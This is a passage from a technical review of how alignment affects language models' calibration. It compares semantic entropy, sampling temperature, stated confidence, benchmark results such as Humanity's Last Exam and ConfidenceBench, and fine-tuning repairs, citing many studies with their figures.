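Finding such a function requires labelled questions, as temperature scaling does. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Huang and colleagues used half of each question set to map each bin's entropy to the average quality of the answers in that bin. On TriviaQA at temperature 1, this lowered the rank error on the other half from 0.059 to 0.026. They warn that the mapping is specific to one benchmark. It also can't distinguish between questions with the same uncertainty.

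### When every sample agrees

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch answers that are wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name one protein variant on one attempt and another on the next. They say the method does not cover errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

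*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same as it. According to a summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors.

The gap follows largely from the definition, because errors chosen for having no spread will have low entropy, often lower than that of right answers. How common such errors are matters more. According to Althoubi's summary, they do not become rarer as models get bigger, and sometimes become more common.

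*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) links the missing spread to alignment. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped them by how many word pairs they shared. The aligned model's answers all fell into one group on 40% of the questions, and on 79% when they were grouped by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning).

Liu also used word pairs to compare Qwen3-14B before and after alignment. The share of questions whose repeated answers all fell into a single group was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the aligned one. In another training sequence, the share rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Liu takes this as evidence that DPO causes the collapse.

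The comparison of the two Qwen3 models is the strongest part of this evidence, but some of the base model's variety probably reflects wording, since two long, rambling answers can make the same claim while sharing few word pairs. The difference between 1.5% and 4.0% is small, and a model trained with a different recipe reached only 0.5% after DPO. The collapse therefore seems to vary a great deal between models, as the rise in ECE did.

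On questions where all ten sampled answers fall into a single group, Liu reports an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for sampling-based methods. This is inevitable, because every such question has an entropy of zero and AUROC counts ties as half. The average uncertainty of the token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.603. This is consistent with the probabilities holding information that ten samples don't show, but the signal is weak.

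TruthfulQA is close to a worst case for this method, because models often confidently repeat its misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also tested semantic entropy on it, with five samples per question, and found an AUC of 0.58. The average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. Althoubi tested how this affects the spread of their final answers, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with reasoning turned on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so training or size can't explain any difference between them. In each mode, each model answered 1,171 problems from five sets, eight times per problem.

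His measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and *n_a* is the number that give the wrong answer *a*. If three out of four wrong answers are the same, *C* is 0.5.

The measure, averaged over problems, was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on a set of maths problems and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA. Because reasoning also makes the model more accurate, the two modes fail on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where each mode had at least two wrong answers, and the measure was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

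Base models' wrong answers to maths problems varied widely in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests. A reasoning model's wrong answers agree more often, so low agreement is a weaker warning sign on the problems it gets wrong. But it also gets fewer problems wrong. Without reasoning, fewer than half the samples were right on 37% of problems, compared with 14% with reasoning. Whether agreement is better or worse calibrated overall depends on which effect is larger.

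Agreement among repeated answers can greatly overstate a model's accuracy, even without a reasoning mode. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed, so agreement overstated its accuracy by at least 28 percentage points. The number is rough because students ran the tests independently and did not record the exact model versions.

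### Raising the sampling temperature

If tuning sharpened the distribution, sampling at a higher temperature should flatten it again. Kuhn and colleagues tested several temperatures on OPT, a family of base models. Higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers, and semantic entropy ranked answers most accurately at a temperature of 0.5. An aligned model's answers vary less, so its best temperature may well be higher.

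Huang and colleagues' results let us check this for two aligned models. The table gives rank-calibration errors on TriviaQA, where lower is better and answer quality is measured by overlap with the reference answer. The disagreement column uses only how much the samples differ, while the paper's version of semantic entropy also uses token probabilities.

| Model | Temperature | Disagreement | Semantic entropy |
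|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 0.6 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.6 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.050 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.0 | 0.126 | 0.059 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.5 | 0.059 | 0.104 |

Disagreement among repeated answers was worse at ranking the chat model's answers than the base model's at temperature 0.6, but about as good at 1.0. For GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 cut its error by more than two thirds. Raising the temperature requires no extra samples, so it is an easy fix for anyone who can see only the answers.

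Semantic entropy got worse at higher temperatures, probably because this version doesn't need the samples to differ. Even when they all agree, it varies with their token probabilities, and a higher temperature adds noise to it. But with one of the four quality scores, GPT-3.5-turbo's semantic entropy improved with temperature.

Raising the sampling temperature soon damages the text. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the right next word a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 10,000 other tokens. At temperature 2.5, the right word's probability falls to about 2%, because the small gains of the 10,000 unlikely tokens add up. Temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions avoids this problem by rescaling only the listed options. Kadavath and colleagues' T of 2.5 therefore worked for multiple-choice confidence but would be a poor setting for sampling free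 text.

Raising the temperature also does little to restore spread where the model's answers have collapsed. On Liu's TruthfulQA questions, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one group was 62% at temperature 0.3, 40% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. The share changed little with sample size, from 46% with three samples to 40% with ten.

### Rephrasing the question

Another way to find hidden uncertainty is to rephrase the question instead of changing the random seed. If a model answers "Jefferson" every time to one wording and "Adams" every time to another, repeated sampling with either wording alone would miss the uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing as a possible extension of their method but did not test it.

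According to Althoubi, when Ding changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. This suggests that part of the agreement among repeated answers came from an option's position rather than its content. Kim and Kang similarly found that the probability of a fixed answer depends heavily on the text before it.

Variation in a model's answers when a question is reworded measures how sensitive the model is to wording, which may not match how likely it is to be wrong. A model would presumably repeat a well-learned misconception however the question was phrased.

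Researchers have also tried to get more varied answers to the original question. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) reports that deliberately generating answers with different meanings gives better uncertainty estimates than existing methods on free-form questions. Liu cites a prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, that recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity without retraining. But a model prompted for alternatives will give them even when it is sure, so the method helps show uncertainty only if the alternatives come with sensible weights.

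### Showing the model its own samples

Kadavath and colleagues drew five answers to a question, listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and asked the model whether a particular one was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" is called P(True). The method requires five answers and one short judgement per question.

Listing the samples alongside the answer to be judged clearly improved the Brier score on short-answer tasks such as trivia and arithmetic, compared with showing that answer alone. The gain was smaller on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. The best results came from combining the samples with 20 worked examples. These experiments used base models, so they do not show whether an aligned model's P(True) is any less overconfident than its other probabilities.

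The table from Farquhar and colleagues is a better guide to aligned models. Semantic entropy, which counts the groups of answers, had an AUROC of 0.790. P(True), which asks the model to judge an answer after seeing all the samples, had an AUROC of only 0.698, even though it used the same ten samples and usually labelled examples as well. P(True) did improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might catch up in very capable models.

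A separate test used semantic entropy and P(True) to discard the most doubtful of 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, and compared how accurate the remaining claims were under each method. Semantic entropy did better until about 20% of the claims had been discarded, after which P(True) did slightly better. The test needed only three new answers for each question about a claim, plus the original claim.

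One reason for caution about P(True) in aligned models is that the model is judging its own answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested this by placing the same answer either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message and asking for the model's confidence. Models were overconfident in answers that appeared as their own. In a related experiment, instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models under three ways of asking for confidence, with or without the chat format. If a model is more confident in an answer because it appears as its own, presenting its samples as someone else's suggestions might make P(True) more accurate without extra samples.

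## Is the confidence a model states better calibrated than its probabilities?

When capable aligned models answer short factual questions, the probabilities they state are often better calibrated than those estimated from repeated answers, especially if the prompt asks for several guesses. Smaller models tend to state numbers near 100% whatever the question. Even where stated confidence has the lower expected calibration error, it often does no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

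### A prediction about an answer already given

A model's stated confidence is a separate prediction from its probability of giving an answer. The model writes the percentage after the answer, so the percentage can be an estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct. A tuned model that says "Jefferson" 99% of the time could still write "70%" after it. Both numbers could be accurate, because the first is how often the model gives the answer and the second is the chance that the answer is correct.

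Whether a model's stated confidence is well calibrated depends on what it has learned about writing percentages. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 method, ADVICE, whose developers attribute overconfidence partly to models stating their confidence without regard to their answers. Such a model would give about the same number whether it had answered a question with "Jefferson" or "Monroe".

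Studies of models' internal activations suggest that stated confidence draws on more than token probabilities, though not always on the best information the model has. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that a model computes its confidence while generating an answer, stores it near the answer and retrieves it when asked. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), one direction in the activations tracked whether the answer was right and another tracked the confidence the model stated. The directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04), so the stated confidence can change while the accuracy signal stays the same.

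### Ways of asking

Tian and colleagues compared the main kinds of prompt, one-stage and two-stage. In one-stage prompting, the model gives its answer and a probability between 0 and 1 in the same reply. In two-stage prompting, it gives only the answer at first, then the probability in reply to a second message.

Either version can ask for one, two or four guesses, each with its own probability. A four-guess reply to the president question might be Jefferson 0.6, Adams 0.2, Monroe 0.1 and Madison 0.05. The guess with the highest probability counts as the answer, which here is Jefferson with a confidence of 0.6.

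The model can also choose from a list of phrases that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues turned each phrase into a probability in two ways. The first used a social media survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested to them. The second used the model's accuracy on held-out questions when it chose that phrase. The second method is a form of recalibration and, like temperature scaling, needs labelled questions, so its ECE isn't directly comparable with the others.

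### Five models on three sets of questions

Tian and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, two Anthropic models and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so the researchers drew ten answers per question and used the most common answer's share as an estimate of its probability.

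In the table, the first number in each cell is for this sampling-based confidence and the second is for one-stage stated confidence with four guesses. AUC is Tian and colleagues' own measure, not AUROC, and higher is better.

| Model | Measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | ECE | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 |
| | AUC | 0.869 → 0.896 | 0.752 → 0.763 | 0.418 → 0.455 |
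| GPT-4 | ECE | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 |
| | AUC | 0.950 → 0.959 | 0.820 → 0.815 | 0.462 → 0.619 |
| Claude 1 | ECE | 0.074 → 0.075 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.432 → 0.372 |
| | AUC | 0.915 → 0.814 | 0.786 → 0.667 | 0.418 → 0.377 |
| Claude 2 | ECE | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 |
| | AUC | 0.882 → 0.890 | 0.762 → 0.711 | 0.319 → 0.473 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | ECE | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 |
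| | AUC | 0.865 → 0.816 | 0.707 → 0.648 | 0.407 → 0.465 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the model's probabilities in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but its AUC was higher in only eight and lower in seven. For GPT-3.5-turbo on SciQ, ECE fell by three quarters, while AUC rose only from 0.752 to 0.763. The model's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy, but was little better for choosing which answers to check.

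The results for Claude 1 were much weaker. Stating its confidence did not improve its ECE on TriviaQA and lowered its AUC on all three sets. With a single guess, its stated confidence on SciQ was worse calibrated than its samples (0.265 against 0.216). Llama-2-70B-Chat had a lower ECE on every set, but its AUC fell on TriviaQA and SciQ.

Tian and colleagues computed Brier scores after temperature scaling, and which method scored better depended on the questions. Sampling scored better for all five models on the ordinary trivia questions of TriviaQA. Stated confidence with four guesses helped most on TruthfulQA, where repeated answers often agree on the same mistake, and it scored better there for all five models. It also scored better on SciQ for every model except Claude 1, though for GPT-4 the difference was only 0.001.

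### Is sampling a fair comparison?

Ten samples give only a crude estimate of confidence, and temperature scaling can't lower that estimate when all ten agree. This probably explains why scaling cut the ECE of GPT-3.5-turbo's samples on SciQ only from 0.256 to 0.180. Scaling cut the ECE of the same model's stated confidence with one guess from 0.234 to 0.084. Tian and colleagues also tried 20 samples for this model and saw no meaningful improvement, as expected if the model still gave the same answer every time to most questions.

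Claude's sampled confidence may have been at a further disadvantage. Tian and colleagues used each closed model's default settings, and Claude's excluded the least likely tokens at each step (a "top-p" of 0.7). This makes samples agree more often, so Claude's sampled confidence was probably higher than its full distribution would have given.

The experiment therefore shows that stated confidence can be better calibrated than the probabilities an outsider can estimate from a few answers, but not that it would be better calibrated than the model's actual option probabilities after temperature scaling.

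### Why several guesses help

For GPT-3.5-turbo on SciQ, the ECE of one-stage stated confidence fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

A simpler explanation is that the alternatives take up some of the probability, which lowers the stated confidence in the top guess whether or not it was too high. GPT-4's results on TriviaQA fit this, since its ECE was already low with one guess, at 0.024, and rose to 0.041 with four. Temperature scaling also closes most of the gap between the two prompts on SciQ, which suggests that extra guesses mainly lower the stated confidence.

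Asking in two stages was usually worse. With one guess, GPT-3.5-turbo's ECE on SciQ was 0.340, and 0.323 when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, both worse than the ECE from its samples.

Phrases worked about as well as numbers. GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.148 when its phrases were converted to probabilities using the survey's values, and 0.028 using values fitted to its own accuracy. GPT-4 used markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, so its stated confidence varied with the questions. It may have recognized the style of a trick question, which would lower its confidence without helping it identify which of its answers were wrong.

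### Round numbers near the top

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They asked five models for an answer and a confidence on eight sets of questions, mostly about reasoning. The models usually stated a multiple of five between 80% and 100%. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in training text, so Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate how people write about confidence.

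With this simple prompt, average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63. Both improved in the more capable models, but even GPT-4 was not far above chance at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

A low ECE can also be misleading. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, although its confidence carried no information about which answers were wrong. Reasoning had lowered the ECE by raising accuracy, while confidence hardly changed.

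Because the stated numbers change so little, their ECE depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.66 on GSM8K but 0.22 on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems. GPT-4's ECEs were 0.31 and 0.11.

Like Tian and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues found that asking for several guesses improves calibration. When GPT-3.5 gave several guesses in one reply, its average ECE over five question sets was 0.178 and its AUROC was 0.652, compared with 0.250 and 0.564 when it reasoned step by step and gave one guess. Sampling five answers with reasoning gave a similar ECE, 0.187, but a higher AUROC, 0.730. On GSM8K, sampling raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927. Agreement among answers was the better signal for arithmetic, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

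Their best calibrated method for GPT-4 combined the two approaches but discarded the stated percentages. They asked the model five times for several ranked guesses, then fitted a probability to each answer so that an answer with twice another's probability would rank above it about two times in three. The average ECE was 0.069, against 0.120 for simple agreement, and the AUROC was almost the same. The order of a model's guesses may be more useful than its stated percentages.

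### Confidence in words

Most users never ask for a percentage, so the confidence a model expresses without being asked matters too. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 MMLU questions. With an ordinary prompt, at most 5% of the answers included any expression of confidence or doubt.

When prompts encouraged expressions of confidence or doubt, 20% of answers contained emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained hedges such as "I'm not sure". The emphatic answers were right more often than the hedged ones (53% versus 32%), but they were still wrong almost half the time.

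An answer that expresses no doubt effectively signals certainty. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to difficult questions about capital cities. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but they chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

Zhou and colleagues link the reluctance to hedge with RLHF. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the RLHF version did the reverse. They also tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on replies that differed in wording. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

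Under the reward formula, a plain answer scores 5.89 points higher than a hedged one. With a KL penalty of *b* = 1, the ideal tuned policy would multiply the starting model's odds of a plain answer over a hedged one by *e*^5.89, or about 360. The reward gap is the same whether or not the model knows the answer, so training pushes the model to drop hedges everywhere.

The human preferences behind this were mild. In the reward model's training data, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked certainty. The experiment covers only one reward model and questions about capitals, and it tested phrases instead of percentages. Still, it offers a plausible reason why a tuned model would write "95%" too often, which the best-guess argument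 could not explain.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely published measurements of stated confidence come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a very hard test of 2,500 questions collected from academics and other experts. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The test uses the root-mean-square version of ECE (the square root of the average squared gap). As with ordinary ECE, accuracy plus RMS error is an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence, and the last column of the table gives this sum. The figures for the first four models come from the paper, and the rest come from a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

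| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 8.5% | 73% | 82% |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4% | 80% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |

GPT-4o's RMS calibration error was 89 points. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can't exceed 100 points, so the average gap must have been at least 79. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was between 82% and 92% on questions it almost always got wrong.

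Errors fell considerably in the newer models, partly because they are more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 50% could come from stating nearly the same confidence as GPT-4o but being right far more often. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did state lower confidence, because their limits are about 80%.

More accurate models did not always have smaller calibration errors. On Scale AI's official *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard (2025), last updated in August 2025, one model had 21.6% accuracy and an error of 72%, while another had 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34%, so the second model's average confidence can't have been above about 54%. Models with almost the same accuracy can state very different levels of confidence, presumably because their developers trained them differently.

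### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) exaggerates overconfidence because its organizers accepted a question only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a model is right on 60% of some kind of question and always states 60%. If the test keeps only the questions it missed, its calibration error is 60 points, although it was perfectly calibrated on the full set. The effect is strongest for the models used for screening and closely related models, and weaker for models released a year later.

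Some of the answer keys were also wrong. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74% to 45%. A good part of the apparent overconfidence on those questions therefore came from faults in the test, but an error of 49% on the full corrected set is still very large.

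Phan and colleagues describe high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, in which a model confidently makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. This is a fair objection to using calibration error to measure how often a model is wrong, but not to using it to measure how well stated confidence matches accuracy.

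### Have newer models improved?

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison between model generations. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there. The researchers ran 15 models on it three times and gave a human volunteer one minute per question with internet access.

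The last column, which is not from their paper, is the Brier score of someone who always states the overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
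| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Anthropic's models improved steadily. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.6, the Brier score fell by 0.088 while a constant forecast's score fell by 0.038, so more than half of the gain came from better confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the same Brier score as Claude Opus 4.6, but more of its score comes from accuracy. The volunteer beat a constant forecast by the most.

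Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, did much worse than Google's previous generation and far worse than a constant forecast. GPT-5 had better (lower) Brier scores at standard and high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than at low effort (0.141).

Stating calibrated confidence is probably easier on this benchmark than in most real use. A model can score well by giving high confidence when asked for a square root and low confidence when asked the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid, even if it can't identify which of two similar answers is wrong. The prompt also states that 25 means a random guess, so the model can easily choose the right number for an unknowable question.

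Even the best of these models can be poorly calibrated on hard questions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of the questions here right and was slightly underconfident on all four kinds, but on HLE it got 34% right and its calibration error was 46%. Its stated confidence evidently falls more slowly than its accuracy as questions get harder.

### Small models and the newest large ones

For small open models, stated confidence is usually less well calibrated than token probability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Gemma-3-4B got 15.7% of its answers right, and its expected calibration error was 0.497 for token probability and 0.783 for stated confidence. Among the models that reliably produced a readable number, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion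 parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that the entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does.

These results extend a finding from Tian and colleagues' tests, where Llama-2-70B-Chat did less well. Stated confidence seems to be better calibrated than a model's probabilities only when the model is capable, though how the model was trained probably matters too.

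Capability alone doesn't make a model's stated confidence well calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked recent models to state their confidence in answers to research-style questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly all its answers, while the confidence stated by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied more widely. After provisional corrections to the scoring, about half of the wrong answers still had a stated confidence above 80%.

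*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model's forecasts of whether it would solve open mathematical conjectures. Across 87 problems, the model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of success, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 for a constant forecast of 10.3%.

Its AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model solved three of the 61 problems to which it gave a probability between 50% and 69%, and six of the 25 between 70% and 89%. The ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes, at least five of which came from two groups of linked problems. Even here, though, the stated probabilities seem to contain some information that a fitted mapping could use.

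## Can changing the aligned model's weights afterwards restore calibration?

Further training on a few thousand exam questions makes small aligned models much less overconfident on similar questions, but there is little evidence that this works better than a well-chosen temperature. Mixing some of the base model's weights back into the aligned model also reduces overconfidence and needs no training, but it makes the model worse at following instructions.

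Unlike scaling with a single temperature, changing the weights can lower a model's confidence on some questions and not others, and it can also change the answers. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may become better calibrated simply by learning the test's subject.

### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Xiao and colleagues repair the finished aligned model, since the earlier versions are often unavailable. In their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), the model learns to give the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The loss is

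$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the question with its options, *y* is the right letter, and *π(y|x)* is the probability the model gives to that letter. This is the usual log loss of supervised fine-tuning, applied to a single token.

Xiao and colleagues designed a separate calibration term for this loss, but it made little difference here, and they report the results without it. The improvement presumably comes from log loss itself, which rewards calibration here as it does in pretraining.

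They trained the four models whose overconfidence they had already measured, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). They made five passes through the data and used a compressed form of LoRA to save memory. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same three sets and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge (school science).

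The table compares CFT with temperature scaling. ECE here is for the top answer. Classwise ECE compares the probability the model gives each letter (A, B, C or D) with how often that letter is right, then averages the four errors.

| Model | Measure | Same sets: before | Temperature | CFT | ARC: before | Temperature | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | ECE | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
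| | Classwise | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Vicuna-7B | ECE | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| | Classwise | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| OLMo-2-7B | ECE | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| | Classwise | 0.087 | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.064 |
| Mistral-7B | ECE | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |
| | Classwise | 0.091 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.110 | 0.091 | 0.061 |

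CFT reduced ECE on the same sets to between 0.024 and 0.065, lower than with temperature scaling for every model. By classwise ECE, however, temperature scaling did better for every model. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did as well as CFT for Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu and better for Vicuna-7B, while CFT did much better for the other two models.

Calibration plots for Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu suggest how the two measures can disagree. The curves for the separate answer letters depart from the diagonal in different ways, and Xiao and colleagues note that these errors cancel when the letters are pooled. A model could be overconfident when it answers A and underconfident when it answers D, and still have a low ECE for its top answers.

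### How strong were the alternatives?

Xiao and colleagues' temperature baseline looks weak. Jin and colleagues fitted a temperature on exam questions for models with the same names and got ECEs about as low as CFT's. The comparison is rough because the question sets differed and because Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B had quite different errors to begin with. But Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu started at a similar ECE in both studies (0.178 and 0.195), and temperature scaling left it at 0.022 in Jin and colleagues' study and 0.113 in Xiao and colleagues'. Part of the reason may be that Xiao and colleagues searched for the temperature with the lowest ECE on a validation set instead of the lowest log loss, and ECE jumps when an answer's confidence crosses the edge of a bin.

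The results for their other baseline, label smoothing, are even harder to explain. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the right letter with a slightly lower number and divides the remainder among the other letters. It should otherwise resemble CFT and, if anything, leave the model less confident. Yet the ECE on the same sets was 0.190 for Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu and 0.187 for Mistral-7B, hardly lower than before. Label smoothing also reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2 to 7 percentage points for three models, while CFT raised it for all four. The training settings probably differed in some other way, so the comparison is weak evidence about which loss is better.

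The best evidence for CFT is that its calibration gains transfer to ARC-Challenge, especially for OLMo-2-7B, where temperature scaling helped little. But ARC-Challenge consists of four-option school science questions, and the training data already included many such questions from OpenBookQA, so the result doesn't show whether the gains extend to a different kind of task.

### Recovering the old calibration or learning the task again

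Besides correcting the model's confidence, CFT raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the same sets and by 2 to 9 points on ARC-Challenge, with the largest gain for Vicuna-7B (from 52% to 62%).

Xiao and colleagues explain this in two ways that don't fit together well. In the main text, they say the model learns domain knowledge, such as the fact that polysaccharides rarely provoke antibodies. In the appendix, they say it "learns patterns rather than knowledge" and that accuracy stays largely unchanged. The second explanation seems closer to the truth, because three thousand questions can teach a model only a small part of medicine, and its confidence fell on questions it had never seen. It probably learned how confident to be on questions of this kind, and possibly also how to answer in this format.

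An aligned model that had lost all trace of its old uncertainty could still learn to be better calibrated if it found something in the questions that predicts its mistakes. It could also reduce ECE by lowering its confidence by the same amount on every question, which requires no information about individual questions. These cases can't be told apart by a fall in ECE alone, and the results include neither AUROC nor Brier scores.

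A direct test would compare the repaired model's confidence with the base model's on each question. If fine-tuning restored the old uncertainty, both models should have low confidence on the same questions, including in subjects that the 3,000 questions did not cover. If it taught the model the task again, agreement should be weaker in those subjects. Varying the number of training questions would also help, since relearning should need many examples and a simple correction of scale should need few.

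### Can a more accurate model be calibrated?

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of when this kind of repair can work. They define a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can have while being perfectly calibrated. A model below the threshold, in the "calibratable regime", can become calibrated without losing accuracy. For a model above it, in the "non-calibratable regime", some calibration error is unavoidable. If the threshold were 60%, a model with 65% accuracy would either remain somewhat miscalibrated or lose five points of accuracy.

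The second half of this follows from the definition. If no perfectly calibrated model gets more than 60% right, then a model that gets 65% right is not perfectly calibrated. Whether such a threshold exists is less obvious. If a model is right on 80% of its answers, keeping every answer and giving each a confidence of 80% brings its ECE to zero without changing its accuracy. A threshold can therefore exist only if the network, or the way developers train it, can't produce such probabilities. Recalibration after training has no such limit. Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find the threshold for a given architecture, so calling a model "calibratable" means little more than that the repair worked on it.

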